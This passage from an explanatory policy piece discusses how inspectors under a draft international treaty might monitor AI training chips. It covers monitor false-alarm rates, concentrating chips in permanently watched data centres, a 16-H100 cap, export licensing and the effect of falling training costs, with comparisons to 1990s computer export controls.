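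Commerce could not keep up with visits to a few hundred computers in the late 1990s, and inspectors of AI chips might have a million to watch. Even a very accurate monitor would produce many false alarms at that scale. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of chips that seemed to be training together. This approach is sensible, but the published tests are too small to show how well it would work.

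However, a million chips could be housed in ten data centres of 100,000 each, and ten buildings are easier to watch than a few hundred computers in 19 countries. Inspectors could stay at each site permanently, and equipment that would be far too expensive for one server would cost little per chip. Cankaya and colleagues designed their recording system for sites of about this size or larger.

The draft treaty would require such concentration by law, since nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. On the same assumption of 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years for a run of 10²⁴ operations. Countries would still have to find any undeclared chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes starting more narrowly, with checks at the data centres that train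 the most powerful models, but acknowledges that these checks would not show what happened elsewhere.

An export authority could borrow part of this idea by licensing chips only for large sites with permanent monitoring. The authority has some leverage because it can refuse the sale. But the buyer's government would have to admit the inspectors, and in 1998 China would not even commit to allowing occasional visits. Smaller companies would also have to rent the chips instead of owning them.

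The limit of 16 chips would not last indefinitely either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that pace, a training run that once took 16 chips five years would take them about three weeks after four years of progress. Officials in the 1990s kept raising their thresholds as ordinary computers became faster, but those enforcing this treaty would have to keep lowering theirs, until they were trying to monitor ordinary computers. To prevent that, the draft would also restrict research into more efficient ways of training AI, which is much more intrusive than any safeguard plan was.
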